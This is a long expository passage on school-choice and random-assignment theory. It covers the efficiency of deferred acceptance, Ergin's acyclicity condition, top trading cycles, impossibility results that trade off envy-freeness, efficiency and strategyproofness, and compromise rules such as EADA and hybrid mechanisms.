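Student 1 ends up at a, student 2 at b and student 3 at c. Students 1 and 2 each have their second choice, which is the other's first choice. If they swapped, both would get their first choice and student 3 would stay at c. But student 3 has higher priority at a than student 2, so the swap would give student 3 justified envy.

Student 3 gained nothing by applying to school a, and the application kept the other two students from getting their first choices. If student 3 had ranked c first, student 3 would still have gone to c, and the other two would have got their first choices. Moreno-García and Torres-Martínez point out that whenever DA is inefficient, some group of students can misreport in this way and make at least one member better off and none worse off. No stable rule prevents this for all priorities, but in the standard school choice model DA is the stable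 rule least vulnerable to such group misreporting on every measure they consider.

Roth also shows that no matching can make *every* student better off than DA does. In DA's last round, some student applies to a school that nobody else has applied to, like c in the example. For everyone to gain, another student would have to take that school and prefer it to the one DA gave them. But then that student would have applied there before the last round, and nobody else had.

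### Ergin's condition on priorities

Ergin (2002), in *Efficient Resource Allocation on the Basis of Priorities*, identified the priorities under which DA is always efficient for students. The condition rules out a particular kind of cycle. For schools with one seat, *Simple dominance of fixed priority top trading cycles* (2022) defines it as three students i, j, k and two schools s, t such that

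i has priority over j at s, j has priority over k at s, and k has priority over i at t.

In the example, students 1, 3 and 2 form such a cycle at schools a and b. Any other cycle can cause the same loss, because we can give i, j and k the rankings of students 1, 3 and 2, with s and t in place of a and b, and let everyone else want other schools. If the schools have more seats, a cycle can cause this loss only if enough other students have high priority at the two schools to fill the remaining seats.

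Ergin proved that DA is Pareto efficient for all student rankings exactly when there is no such cycle. The same condition prevents groups of students from gaining by misreporting their rankings under DA. Narita (2021), in *Comment on "Efficient Resource Allocation on the Basis of Priorities"*, found that Ergin's proof needed two corrections and gave another proof of the theorem.

For one-seat schools, the condition means that each student's place in the priority order can differ by at most one between any two schools. A single exam ranking used by every school meets this condition. Priority for living nearby usually doesn't, because a child can be near the top at the local school and near the bottom elsewhere. Priorities drawn at random separately for each school almost never meet it. With ten students and two schools, once the first school's order is set, only 89 of the 3,628,800 possible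 orders at the second meet the condition, or about 1 in 41,000.

### How many students could gain

A cycle in the priorities makes a loss possible, but students' preferences determine whether it occurs. In *The Large and Likely Inefficiency of Stable Matching Mechanisms*, Ortega, Ziegler and colleagues (2024) counted the students who could move to a better school without hurting anyone. If we draw an arrow from each student to every student whose school they prefer, the students who can gain this way are exactly those on a closed loop of arrows, because everyone on a loop can take the next student's school.

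When there are as many students as schools, each school has one seat, and rankings and priorities are random, most students make many applications before DA places them. Each failed application creates an arrow, and large markets have so many arrows that almost all students belong to one group in which everyone can reach everyone else by following them. Ortega and colleagues prove that the share of students who can't gain tends to zero as the market grows. They also prove that any efficient matching that improves on DA helps almost all students, so efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance and other such mechanisms differ little in how many they help.

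No such improvement can benefit the students who need help most, those whom DA leaves without a place or assigns to their last choice.

The share of students who can't gain falls slowly, at a rate of about 1/ln n. It includes everyone who already has their first choice. Ortega and colleagues report that this group makes up 41% of students in New York, 47% in Budapest and 73% in Boston. These figures come from submitted lists, which often leave out schools that a family would like but doesn't expect to get. With estimated full preferences, the Budapest figure falls to 11%. Similar priorities across schools also reduce the scope for gains, but more than half of the students could still gain in simulations with moderately similar priorities.

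### Trading priorities

Top trading cycles (TTC) is strategyproof and efficient for students, but it isn't stable. In each round, students point to their favourite schools and schools point to their highest-priority students. The students in a closed loop get the schools they point to and leave.

In the example with schools a, b and c, student 1 points to b, which points to student 2. Student 2 points to a, which points to student 1. Students 1 and 2 trade priorities and get their first choices, and student 3 goes to c.

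The result is Pareto efficient because, as under serial dictatorship, a student could do better only by taking a place from someone who left in an earlier round.

TTC is strategyproof because students lose nothing by trying first for the schools they like better. Suppose a chain of arrows leads from a school to a student, so that the student could close a loop by pointing to that school. Nobody in the chain can leave before the student does, so the student can still get that school in a later round.

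These trades can leave other students worse off than under DA. If student 2 in the example instead ranks the schools a, c, b, DA gives b to student 1, c to student 2 and a to student 3, with a rank sum of 4. TTC lets students 1 and 2 trade as before, and student 3 falls from first choice to last. The rank sum rises to 5, so the average rank is worse than under DA, and student 3 has justified envy.

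A rule that is both efficient and strategyproof must allow some justified envy. Ortega and Klein cite a result that, among such rules, TTC causes as little justified envy as possible.

### No strategyproof rule improves on deferred acceptance

Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues prove that no strategyproof rule can keep DA's result when it is efficient and improve on it when it isn't.

Suppose such a rule makes the swap in the original example, so that student 1 gets b. If student 1's true ranking is instead b, c, a, DA gives c to student 1, b to student 2 and a to student 3. This matching is Pareto efficient, so the new rule must choose it too. But student 1 could get b by reporting b, a, c, so the rule isn't strategyproof.

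In general, a matching that improves on DA must place the same students as DA. It can't leave out anyone DA placed, since that would make them worse off. It also can't fill a seat that DA left empty, because the student who took it would have to prefer it to their DA assignment, and DA never leaves such a seat empty.

Suppose a rule improves on DA and gives student i a school s that i prefers to DA's choice. Now suppose instead that s is the only school i finds acceptable. If i reports this truthfully, DA leaves i unplaced, because otherwise i could have gained under DA by submitting this short list when the original preferences were the true ones. The improved rule places the same students as DA, so it also leaves i unplaced. But i could get s from the improved rule by submitting the original, longer list, so the rule is not strategyproof.

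The theorem holds even if the improved rule is neither stable nor fully efficient. So if a district uses DA, any change that helps some students and hurts none will give somebody a reason to lie.

### What this costs in New York and Boston

Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues measured the loss using the preference lists that almost 79,000 New York eighth graders submitted in 2006–2007. Many schools there give several students the same priority, so DA uses a lottery to break ties. This can cause inefficiency that the schools' actual priorities don't require. If the three students in the example had tied at school a, and a lottery had ordered them 1, 3, 2, the swap would violate only the priority that the lottery gave student 3.

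On average, about 1,490 students, or 1.9%, could move to a better school without violating any real priority or hurting anyone. The theorem implies that the city must give up these gains to keep the mechanism strategyproof. If the city also ignored stability, a further 4,300 students, or 5.5%, could gain, about 42% of them by one place on their list. But almost 35,000 students would then be in at least one blocking pair, or about eight for every student who gained from ignoring stability. More than 90% of these pairs involve programmes that rank applicants themselves, so many schools would have a reason to bypass the assignment. None of the 5,613 students without a place would get one.

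These gains assume that families would submit the same lists under a rule that rewards lying. The lists reflect families' true preferences mainly because DA gave most families no reason to misreport, so the actual gains from replacing it might be smaller.

How a district breaks ties also affects efficiency. New York officials first wanted to give each student a separate lottery number at every school. A single number for all schools gave 32,105 students their first choice, compared with 29,850 under separate numbers. With separate numbers, two students can each win the lottery at the school the other wants. The city chose the single number, although it left about 190 more students without a place.

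In Boston, the same calculations for about 2,900 elementary school applicants showed almost no possible gains. Only 6.5 students on average could move to a better school without violating a priority, and ignoring stability would help an average of 0.26 more. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to geography, transport and the children's ages. If parents of young children mostly want a nearby school, and living nearby gives them priority there, few of them would gain by trading places. A district should run these calculations on its own data before giving up strategyproofness or stability.

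### Stability and high-ranked choices

A stable matching can be Pareto efficient without being rank efficient. In the running example, Ana and Ben rank the schools A, B, C and Cleo ranks them A, C, B. Suppose Cleo has the highest priority at A. Every stable matching then gives her A, because otherwise she and A would form a blocking pair. B goes to whichever of Ana and Ben has higher priority there, and the other gets C, for a rank sum of 6.

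But every rank-efficient rule assigns Cleo to C with certainty, which gives a rank sum of 5. She then has justified envy, because someone with lower priority holds A.

This conflict differs from the swap between students 1 and 2 because here any change to the stable matching hurts someone. The conflict remains even if all schools use the same priority order, which meets Ergin's condition.

The loss can be very large. Suppose every school gives priority to student 1, then 2, then 3, then 4:

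| Student | Ranking | Stable matching | Rank | Lowest rank sum | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, D, B, C | A | 1 | D | 2 |
| 2 | A, B, C, D | B | 2 | A | 1 |
| 3 | B, A, C, D | C | 3 | B | 1 |
| 4 | C, B, A, D | D | 4 | C | 1 |

The stable matching has a rank sum of 10, and the alternative has a rank sum of 5. Student 1 would have to move down one place for the other three to move up a total of six places. TTC also chooses the stable matching here, because every school points to the same student. Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance can't improve this matching, because it is already Pareto efficient.

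The same pattern works with n students. The stable matching has a rank sum of 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2, which is n/2 times the lowest possible sum of n + 1. With 100 students, the average rank is 50.5 in the stable matching and 1.01 in the matching with the lowest sum.

No matching that is both stable and Pareto efficient can have a worse ratio than this. Students choosing one at a time in some order can reproduce any Pareto-efficient matching, and the student who chooses kth gets their kth choice or better. The rank sum is therefore at most n(n + 1)/2. The sum can be n only if everyone can have their first choice, in which case DA gives it to them.

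If the stable matching isn't Pareto efficient, the ranks can be even worse. Ortega and Klein cite an example by Onur Kesten in which DA gives every student their last or second-last choice. Pareto improvements can repair some of these losses, but *What Pareto-Efficiency Adjustments Cannot Fix* (2025) shows that the resulting matching may still be very unequal and have poor ranks. The paper proves tight bounds on how bad the ranks can be under stable rules and under rules that improve on them, and notes that TTC has the same weakness.

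Typical losses are much smaller than these worst cases, as the simulations and the Budapest data described earlier show.

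## Testing envy-freeness against efficiency and strategyproofness

Without priorities, stability is not a concern, but combining envy-freeness with efficiency still conflicts with strategyproofness. Probabilistic serial (PS) is sd-envy-free and ordinally efficient, but agents can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. Random serial dictatorship (RSD) is strategyproof but can produce envy and waste. Several theorems show that no other rule avoids this trade-off. The theorems use different strengths of fairness, efficiency and strategyproofness, so a designer needs to know which combinations each one rules out.

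### A proof with three students

*Fairness and Efficiency in a Random Assignment* (Nesterov, 2014) proves that no rule is simultaneously sd-envy-free, strategyproof and ex post efficient when there are three or more students and an equal number of items. Ex post efficiency requires only that every matching the rule draws is Pareto efficient.

Take the lists we used earlier to test for envy. Student 1 ranks the items a, b, c, student 2 ranks them a, c, b, and student 3 ranks them b, a, c. Efficiency excludes two outcomes:

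- Student 3 never gets a. Whoever had b would prefer a, and student 3 would prefer b, so they would swap.
- Student 2 never gets b. Student 3 would then have c, and both would gain from a swap.

Envy-freeness determines everything else. Students 1 and 2 both rank a first, so each must have a half chance of it, and student 2 gets c the other half of the time. Students 1 and 3 have the same two favourites, so they must have the same chance of missing both. Half of c is left for them, which gives each a 1/4 chance of c. The table must therefore be:

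| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Student 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Student 3 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

Suppose student 3 reports a, b, c instead. All three lists start with a, so each student gets it with probability 1/3. Student 2 still never gets b, because whoever had c would want to swap, so student 2 gets c with probability 2/3. Students 1 and 3 now have identical lists and must get identical lotteries, with probability 1/3 for a, 1/2 for b and 1/6 for c.

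The lie raises student 3's chance of getting a or b from 3/4 to 5/6, so the rule isn't strategyproof.

PS produces these tables, and this is the lie that helped the student under PS. Any efficient and sd-envy-free rule must give the same tables here, so the incentive to lie isn't specific to the eating procedure. Like the proof about rank-efficient rules, this one extends to larger markets by adding students who each have a different extra item as their favourite.

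The proof uses only a small part of strategyproofness. Student 3 swaps their top two items, and this changes their chance of getting their third choice. Nesterov shows that no rule can be ex post efficient and sd-envy-free while also meeting the weaker requirement that such swaps don't change the chances of getting lower-ranked items.

### The same conflict seen from RSD

Bogomolnaia and Moulin's result that RSD is the only strategyproof and ex post efficient rule for three students that treats equals equally gives another proof. An sd-envy-free rule treats equals equally, so RSD is the only candidate. We can derive its table for the example by changing one list at a time:

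1. If all three students report a, b, c, equal treatment gives everyone a one-third chance of each item.
2. Student 2 switches to a, c, b. Reordering the lower choices can't change the chance of the first, so student 2 keeps a one-third chance of a. Efficiency rules out b, so student 2 gets c with probability 2/3. The other two split the rest equally and get 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6.
3. Student 3 switches to b, a, c. The chance of c stays at 1/6, and efficiency now rules out a, so student 3 gets b with probability 5/6.
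4. If student 1 had reported a, c, b, student 3 would have got b for certain, and students 1 and 2 would have split a and c equally. Student 1's chance of a can't depend on the order of b and c, so it is 1/2 with the true list too. That leaves student 1 with a 1/6 chance of b and a 1/3 chance of c.

This is the RSD table that failed the sd-envy-freeness test earlier. Nesterov also shows that RSD is still the only possible rule for three students if we weaken equal treatment to require only that no student's lottery is strictly dominated by that of another student with the same list.

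### Asking for less fairness and more efficiency

RSD meets three weaker fairness requirements. It is weakly sd-envy-free, it treats equals equally, and it gives every student a lottery at least as good as an equal chance of every item. The last holds because each student is equally likely to have any place in the queue, and the student who chooses kth gets one of their k favourites. With three students, RSD is also ordinally efficient.

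With four or more students, RSD can be wasteful, and no strategyproof rule can remove the waste and keep any one of these three guarantees:

- Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved in 2001 that no rule is ordinally efficient, strategyproof and treats equals equally.
- Nesterov proved the same with weak sd-envy-freeness in place of equal treatment.
- Nesterov also proved it with the equal-chance guarantee in place of equal treatment.

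None of the three fairness requirements implies another, so these are separate results.

Mennle and Seuken prove the first much as in the steps above, except that two chains of changes lead to a contradiction. In the last market, students 1 and 2 rank four items in the order a, b, c, d; student 3 ranks them a, b, d, c; and student 4 ranks them a, d, b, c. One chain gives student 3 a 1/6 chance of c. The other passes through a market in which student 3 reports b, a, d, c and can have at most a 1/12 chance of c. Under a strategyproof rule, swapping a and b in student 3's report can't change that student's chance of c, so no such rule exists.

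Mennle and Seuken also split strategyproofness into upper invariance, the property that rank-efficient rules lack, and two other conditions on what happens when a student swaps two neighbouring items on their list:

- The student's chances of the items ranked below both stay the same (lower invariance).
- If the student's lottery changes at all, the item that moved up becomes more likely and the item that moved down becomes less likely.

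Upper and lower invariance are enough for the impossibility. PS gives up only lower invariance. Mennle and Seuken prove that with four or more students, no rule can give up only upper invariance and keep PS's other main properties, which are ordinal efficiency, indifference to the names of students and items, and a guarantee that nobody can change another student's lottery without changing their own.

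The equal-chance guarantee matters when a district or employer wants to replace a system that ignores preferences. Nesterov's example is Japanese teachers who are assigned to more than 80 Japanese schools abroad regardless of where they want to go. A reformer might give every teacher an equal chance of every school and then let them trade chances until no beneficial trades remain. The theorem implies that any such procedure gives some teachers a reason to lie about their preferences.

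RSD meets the guarantee, so the same theorem also limits attempts to improve on it. With four or more students, no strategyproof rule can both be always ordinally efficient and give every student a lottery at least as good as under RSD. Nesterov leaves open whether a strategyproof rule could remove some of RSD's waste.

Weak sd-envy-freeness asks for so little that it can allow envy that is almost certain. In one of Nesterov's examples, all three students rank the items a, b, c:

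| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Student 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Student 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

No lottery dominates another. But if student 2 values a at 1 and c at 0, they envy student 1 when they value b at less than 1/2 and envy student 3 when they value it at more. Nesterov's best argument for the requirement is that a student whose lottery is strictly dominated can prove unequal treatment from the submitted lists and the published chances, without convincing a court of how much they value each item.

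### When students report values

Would it help to collect more than rankings? Hylland and Zeckhauser's equal-budget rule does, and it still rewards some lies.

Lin Zhou proved in 1990 that with three or more students, no rule based on reported values is strategyproof, efficient in expected value and symmetric. Symmetry means that students who report the same values get the same expected value, a weaker condition than the one in Gale's original conjecture. Anno (2024), in *Note on Gale's conjecture in one-sided matching problems*, shows that the impossibility holds under an even weaker symmetry requirement.

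Zhou's theorem applies with as few as three students because efficiency in expected value is harder to achieve than ordinal efficiency. RSD is ordinally efficient with three students, but in Hylland and Zeckhauser's example, equal budgets gave all three a higher expected value than RSD did.

### Ties, shared rankings and several items each

Under PS with strict rankings, student 3's lie was risky because it lowered their chance of b. If students can be indifferent, a lie can help without that risk. Katta and Sethuraman change the example so that one student likes a and b equally and prefers both to c, while the others still rank the items a, b, c and a, c, b. An ordinally efficient and sd-envy-free rule must give the indifferent student b with probability 3/4 and c with probability 1/4. By claiming to rank the items a, b, c, this student gets a, b and c with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6.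 The student likes a and b equally, so lowering the chance of c from 1/4 to 1/6 makes them strictly better off. With ties, ordinal efficiency and sd-envy-freeness are therefore incompatible even with weak strategyproofness.

Sethuraman and Ye found that the conflict remains when students have very similar preferences. In their setting, everyone ranks time slots from earliest to latest, and people differ only in which neighbouring slots they regard as equally good. With three or more people, no rule is ex post efficient, sd-envy-free and weakly strategyproof. With four or more, no rule is strategyproof and ordinally efficient while treating equals equally.

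A different restriction does remove the conflict: everyone has the same strict ranking and differs only in how far down the list an item is still better than nothing. This describes jobs with deadlines, where an earlier slot is always better and any slot after the deadline is worthless. Moulin and Bogomolnaia (2002), in *A simple random assignment problem with a unique solution*, prove that PS is then ordinally efficient, strategyproof and sd-envy-free. A designer can use this result only if the common order is known in advance and nobody is indifferent between two useful slots.

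Another restriction is single-peaked preferences, where the items lie along a line, such as the floors of a building, and people like an item less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2016) cites a result by Kasajima that the 2001 theorem still holds with such preferences.

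The conflict is worse when each person receives several items, as in course allocation. In *Random assignment with multi-unit demands*, Aziz (2014) proves that no rule in this setting can be at once ordinally efficient, weakly strategyproof and unaffected by the names of people and items. In his example, two people get two items each. Person 1 ranks the items a, b, c, d and person 2 ranks them b, c, a, d.

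- If person 2 reports b, a, c, d instead, efficiency and symmetry give person 2 all of b and half of each of c and d.
- If person 1 reports b, a, c, d instead, person 1 gets all of a and half of each of b and d.

Either lie gives the liar an expected 1.5 items out of a, b and c. The truthful lotteries can't give both people more than that, because there are only three such items to share. So at least one of them has a lie that produces a strictly dominating lottery.

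Two students who coordinate can act like one person who wants two items. Aziz uses this to show that, with four students and one item each, every ordinally efficient and symmetric rule lets some group lie in a way that clearly benefits all its members. For example, suppose that under PS students 1 and 2 rank the items a, b, c, d and students 3 and 4 rank them b, c, a, d. If everyone is truthful, students 1 and 2 each get a with probability 1/2, c with probability 1/4 and d with probability 1/4. If both instead report b, a, c, d, each gets b rather than c with probability 1/4, and their chances of getting a and d stay the same.

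### Proofs found by computer

With four students and four items there are 24⁴ = 331,776 possible sets of preference lists, so finding a chain of changes that ends in a contradiction can be hard. A computer can do the search if the requirements are written as constraints on unknown probabilities. Strategyproofness consists of linear inequalities, such as the one that prevents a lie from raising a student's chance of getting one of their top two items. Efficiency adds either-or conditions. For example, if student 1 prefers a to b and student 2 prefers b to a, then either student 1 must have no chance of b or student 2 must have no chance of a.

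An SMT solver combines logic with arithmetic, so it can handle constraints joined by "or", which ordinary linear programming can't. If the solver finds that no probabilities satisfy all the constraints, no rule meets all the requirements. Researchers can then look for a small set of constraints that contradict each other and turn that set into a proof.

Brandl and colleagues applied this method to a more general problem, in which a group uses a lottery to choose one outcome for everybody, as in a vote. Assignment is a special case in which the outcomes are whole matchings and each person is indifferent between matchings that give them the same item. Brandl and colleagues proved that with at least four people and four outcomes, no rule that treats people and outcomes symmetrically is both efficient and weakly strategyproof if people may be indifferent between outcomes. The contradiction involves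 94 constraints on 47 sets of preferences. The proof assistant Isabelle checked the result, so readers don't have to trust the search program.

As a result about group choice, this theorem is stronger than the earlier ones because it needs only weak strategyproofness. It doesn't add a new limit on assignment rules. When rankings are strict and everyone gets one item, PS is efficient, symmetric and weakly strategyproof, so the general impossibility doesn't apply.

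### Which demands can be met together

The table lists the combinations of properties that the theorems rule out. The last column gives the smallest number of participants for which each proof works.

| Fairness | Efficiency | Protection against lying | Preferences | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sd-envy-free | Ex post | Strategyproof | Strict | 3 |
| Equal treatment of equals | Ordinal | Strategyproof | Strict | 4 |
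| Weakly sd-envy-free | Ordinal | Strategyproof | Strict | 4 |
| Equal-chance guarantee | Ordinal | Strategyproof | Strict | 4 |
| Same expected value for the same reported values | In expected value | Strategyproof | Reported values | 3 |
| sd-envy-free | Ordinal | Weakly strategyproof | Ties allowed | 3 |
| sd-envy-free | Ex post | Weakly strategyproof | Common order with ties | 3 |
| Equal treatment of equals | Ordinal | Strategyproof | Common order with ties | 4 |
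| Names don't matter | Ordinal | Weakly strategyproof | Strict, several items each | 2 |
| Names don't matter | Ordinal | No group lie that clearly helps every member | Strict | 4 |

*Fairness and efficiency in strategy-proof object allocation mechanisms* (Nesterov, 2017) extends the results in the first, third and fourth rows to markets where students may prefer getting nothing to getting some of the items.

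If the designer gives up one demand, there is a known rule that meets the other two:

| Demands met | Rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| sd-envy-freeness and ordinal efficiency | Probabilistic serial | Some lies pay |
| Ordinal efficiency and strategyproofness | Students choose in a fixed order | The same students always choose last |
| sd-envy-freeness and strategyproofness | Everyone gets an equal chance of every item | Preferences have no effect |
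| Envy-freeness and efficiency for reported values | Equal budgets | Some lies pay |

Random serial dictatorship (RSD) is strategyproof but meets only the weaker forms of fairness and efficiency, so it is a sensible default when the main worry is that participants will lie about their preferences.

The choice between PS and RSD matters less when every item has many copies. Agents then no longer gain by lying under PS, and Nesterov cites a result by Che and Kojima that RSD approaches ordinal efficiency. A district with a few large schools may therefore lose little under either rule. These results don't apply to a housing cooperative in which every flat is different.

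### Envy-freeness against rank efficiency

Rank efficiency conflicts with envy-freeness even if everyone tells the truth. In the running example, Ana, Ben and Cleo all rank A first, so sd-envy-freeness requires that each have a one-third chance of A. But every rank-efficient rule assigns Cleo to C.

Cleo's lottery can still be weakly sd-envy-free. If Ana and Ben toss a coin for A and the loser gets C, each has an equal chance of Cleo's first choice and her last, while Cleo is certain to get B, her second choice. She envies them only if she prefers A to B more strongly than she prefers B to C.

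The example with items a, b and c rules out weak sd-envy-freeness too. Students 1 and 2 both rank a first, so the best possible result is two first choices and one second choice. Only one matching achieves this, with student 1 getting a, student 2 getting c and student 3 getting b. If student 2 got a instead and student 3 kept b, student 1 would get c, their last choice.

Every rank-efficient rule must therefore choose this matching with probability 1. Student 2 gets c but prefers student 1's item, a, under any utilities consistent with student 2's ranking. The proof extends to larger markets as before, so with three or more students, no rank-efficient rule is even weakly sd-envy-free. This includes the rank-minimizing rule and every rank-maximal rule.

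Avoiding the envy worsens the average rank in this example from 1.33, under the rank-efficient matching, to 1.58, under PS. Equal treatment of equals does not conflict with rank efficiency, because a rank-minimizing rule can choose at random among the best matchings.

A designer who cares only about the number of first choices has more options. Students 1 and 2 could toss a coin for a, with the loser getting c. Two students would still get their first choice, and nobody's lottery would be strictly dominated, but student 1 would get their last choice half the time. *Favoring Eagerness for Remaining Items* (Guo, Sikdar and colleagues, 2021) proposes a rule that always gives as many first choices as possible and is weakly sd-envy-free.

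The Boston mechanism, once common in school choice, fills each school with students who rank it first, then gives any remaining seats to students who rank it second, and so on. An item, here a seat, therefore goes to a student who ranks it highest, unless all such students get something they like better. Guo and colleagues prove that a rule with this property can't be weakly sd-envy-free if, whenever students' lists start with the same items in the same order, it also gives those students equal chances of getting each of those items.

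### Minimizing the worst rank

The housing cooperatives in Uruguay care most about the family that does worst, so a natural aim is to make the lowest-ranked flat any family might get as high on that family's list as possible. Demeulemeester and Pereyra prove that with three or more people, no sd-envy-free rule always achieves this.

The same example shows why. Everyone can get one of their top two items, but only if student 2 gets c for certain and students 1 and 3 share a and b. Student 2 then has no chance of getting a, their first choice, while at least one of the others has some chance of getting it.

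Weak sd-envy-freeness is possible here, but the assignment is inefficient. If student 2 gets c for certain and students 1 and 3 each have some chance of both a and b, neither of their lotteries dominates c for student 2. But student 1 prefers a to b and student 3 prefers b to a, so both would gain by trading their chances. After the trade, student 1 gets a for certain, and student 2 strictly envies student 1.

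Under these rules, Cleo can gain from the same lie she could use against a rank-efficient rule, because her true list again gets her C for certain. Demeulemeester and Pereyra prove that with three or more people, no rule that minimizes the worst rank satisfies even upper invariance.

A cooperative that insists on sd-envy-freeness may have to accept much worse outcomes for some families. Demeulemeester and Pereyra prove that with 1,000 people and random rankings, the lowest possible worst rank averages at most 9. Their simulations suggest that under PS, somebody would have a chance of getting an item near the bottom of their 1,000-item list.

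## Choosing what to give up: compromise rules and how people use them

Since no rule meets every demand, a designer has to decide which demand to relax and how far. A school district that uses deferred acceptance (DA) can relax stability by asking students to waive priorities that do them no good. A housing office that uses random serial dictatorship (RSD) can relax strategyproofness by running a fairer or more efficient rule some of the time. The results also depend on how people fill in their preference forms, which economists have tested with parents, university students and language models.

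### Waiving priorities that do no good

Onur Kesten proposed efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance (EADA) in 2010. It removes applications that only get in other students' way. A student is an "interrupter" at a school if the school holds the student for a while, rejects somebody else in the meantime, and later rejects the student too. Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten (2024), in *School Choice with Consent*, describe the procedure:

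1. When submitting their lists, students say whether they consent to waive priorities that turn out not to help them.
2. The computer runs DA.
3. It finds the last round in which a school rejects a consenting interrupter, and deletes that school from the interrupter's list.
4. It runs DA again with the shortened list and repeats step 3 until there are no consenting interrupters.

In the earlier example, DA leaves students 1 and 2 wanting to swap. Student 1 ranks the schools b, a, c, and students 2 and 3 rank them a, b, c. School a's priority order is 1, 3, 2, and school b's is 2, 1, 3. Under DA, school a holds student 3 and rejects student 2 in the first round, then rejects student 3 in the third. Student 3 is the only interrupter.

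If student 3 has consented, the computer deletes a from their list and runs DA again. Student 2 is now the only applicant to a. Students 1 and 3 apply to b, which keeps student 1, and student 3 then gets c, as before. Students 1 and 2 get their first choices.

Student 3 now has justified envy towards student 2, but would still have got c after refusing consent. Consenting never changes a student's own assignment.

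Qianfeng Tang and Jingsheng Yu found a simpler version for the case where everyone consents. It runs DA, finalises the places at every school that rejected nobody, removes those schools and their students, and repeats the process with the rest. In the example, c rejected nobody, so student 3 leaves with c and the other two then get their first choices. Removing these students prevents no gains, because nobody who remains wants to trade with them. Anyone who preferred such a school to their own would have applied there and been rejected.

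The same reasoning shows whom EADA can't help. Freer and colleagues give an example with four students and four schools in which the rules produce these ranks, with RM standing for the rank-minimizing rule:

| | DA | EADA | RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Student 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Student 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Student 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Rank sum | 11 | 9 | 7 |

Student 3 gets their last choice under DA and EADA. RM gives student 3 their first choice but makes student 1 worse off than under DA. *Unimprovable Students and Inequality in School Choice* (2024) raises the possibility that EADA's gains go mainly to high achievers, so a district should check which students benefit as well as how many.

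Cerrone and colleagues describe a 2015 case in which an Amsterdam court refused to let families swap places after DA had assigned them. A swap could let a student with a bad lottery number get ahead of one with a better number. Families could also apply to popular schools they didn't want, then trade those places for ones they preferred. EADA with consent meets the first objection, because any student whose priority is violated has agreed to waive it. It doesn't fully meet the second, because EADA isn't strategyproof either.

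In 2019, the education ministry in Flanders took the first steps towards adopting EADA. A law there requires that no two students would both prefer to swap their assigned places. When Cerrone and colleagues wrote, the ministry was waiting for a further legal reform.

### What remains of stability

Kesten replies to student 3's complaint that no stable matching would give them school a either. But the same reply works for any rule that improves on DA, because DA already gives each student the best school they could get in a stable matching. So it isn't a reason to choose EADA over other such rules.

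Another reply is that upholding the complaint would not help student 3. Student 3 would take the place at a from student 2. Student 2 would then claim b, where they have the highest priority, and displace student 1. Student 1 would in turn claim a, where they have the highest priority, and displace student 3. A matching is "essentially stable" if every complaint ends with the complainant losing the claimed place in this way, and EADA always produces such a matching. This reply may not satisfy the family, who can still point to a child with lower priority in the seat they wanted.

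EADA also limits priority violations in one sense. Suppose we list every pair of students in which the first has justified envy towards the second. Any other Pareto-efficient matching that avoids some of EADA's pairs creates new ones. This guarantee is weak, because the lists for two matchings often overlap only partly.

EADA can do worse if we count blocking pairs instead. *The Trade-off Between Minimal Instability and Larger Improvements over Deferred Acceptance* (Knipe and Ortega, 2025) shows that another matching sometimes helps more students than EADA and creates fewer blocking pairs. It also shows that any rule that is minimally unstable in the first sense will sometimes help only a few students when many could have gained. These are particular cases, however, and Ortega and colleagues proved that in large random markets every efficient improvement on DA helps almost everyone.

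### Which lies still pay

As the earlier proof showed, any rule that improves on DA sometimes lets a student gain by lying. In that proof, student 1's true ranking of the schools is b, c, a. They get c if they report it truthfully, but b if they move a above c.

*Improving the Deferred Acceptance with Minimal Compromise* (Afacan, Dur and colleagues, 2022) shows that every improvement on DA can reward this kind of lie, but that EADA never rewards the opposite kind. Let s be the school that a student gets by telling the truth.

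- A promoting lie keeps every school that the student likes less than s below s. It can move s up or reorder the schools above it.
- A demoting lie keeps every school that the student likes more than s above s. It can move less-liked schools above s.

A rule is strategyproof exactly when neither kind of lie ever helps, even though some lies belong to neither kind, such as swapping a school above s with one below it. Under EADA, no promoting lie ever helps, so a family that gets its third choice by being truthful couldn't have done better by reordering its top three.

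The published version, Afacan, Dur and colleagues (2026), compares rules by the set of students each leaves with justified envy. It shows that EADA is minimally unfair among Pareto-efficient rules that meet a simple incentive condition called top-manipulation-proofness. This means that no other such rule always limits justified envy to students who have it under EADA, and sometimes to only some of them. EADA also meets a stronger condition, upper-manipulation-proofness. The draft shows that this kind of result requires an incentive condition, because without one EADA is not minimally unfair among the efficient rules that improve on DA.

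Like RM, EADA gives students no obvious way to gain by lying. It is also "regret-free", meaning that a student who told the truth can't be certain, after seeing the result, that any particular lie would have been better. These guarantees are most useful when families know little about each other's preferences. Freer and colleagues cite a result by Umut Dur and Thayer Morrill that EADA no longer improves on DA for everyone once students respond strategically to each other.

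### Mixing two rules

A designer can also relax strategyproofness by degrees. Mennle and Seuken measure how much of it a rule keeps. Set the value of a student's least favourite item at 0. A rule is r-partially strategyproof if truth-telling is always best for every student whose values satisfy

u(b) ≤ r × u(a) whenever the student prefers a to b.

With r = 1, the guarantee covers every student, so the rule is strategyproof. With r = 0.8, it covers students who value each choice at most 80% as much as the one ranked just above it. A rule's degree of strategyproofness is the largest r for which the guarantee holds, and a degree of 0 means there is no guarantee.

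A hybrid rule collects the lists and then runs a manipulable rule ψ with probability β and a strategyproof rule φ otherwise. The resulting table of probabilities is

(1 − β)φ + βψ.

Mennle and Seuken prove that a designer who accepts any degree below 1, however close to 1, can give ψ a positive share under three conditions:

- φ is strategyproof.
- ψ is upper invariant: swapping two neighbouring items on a list never changes the chance of an item ranked above both.
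- Whenever such a swap changes the student's lottery under ψ, it also changes it under φ.

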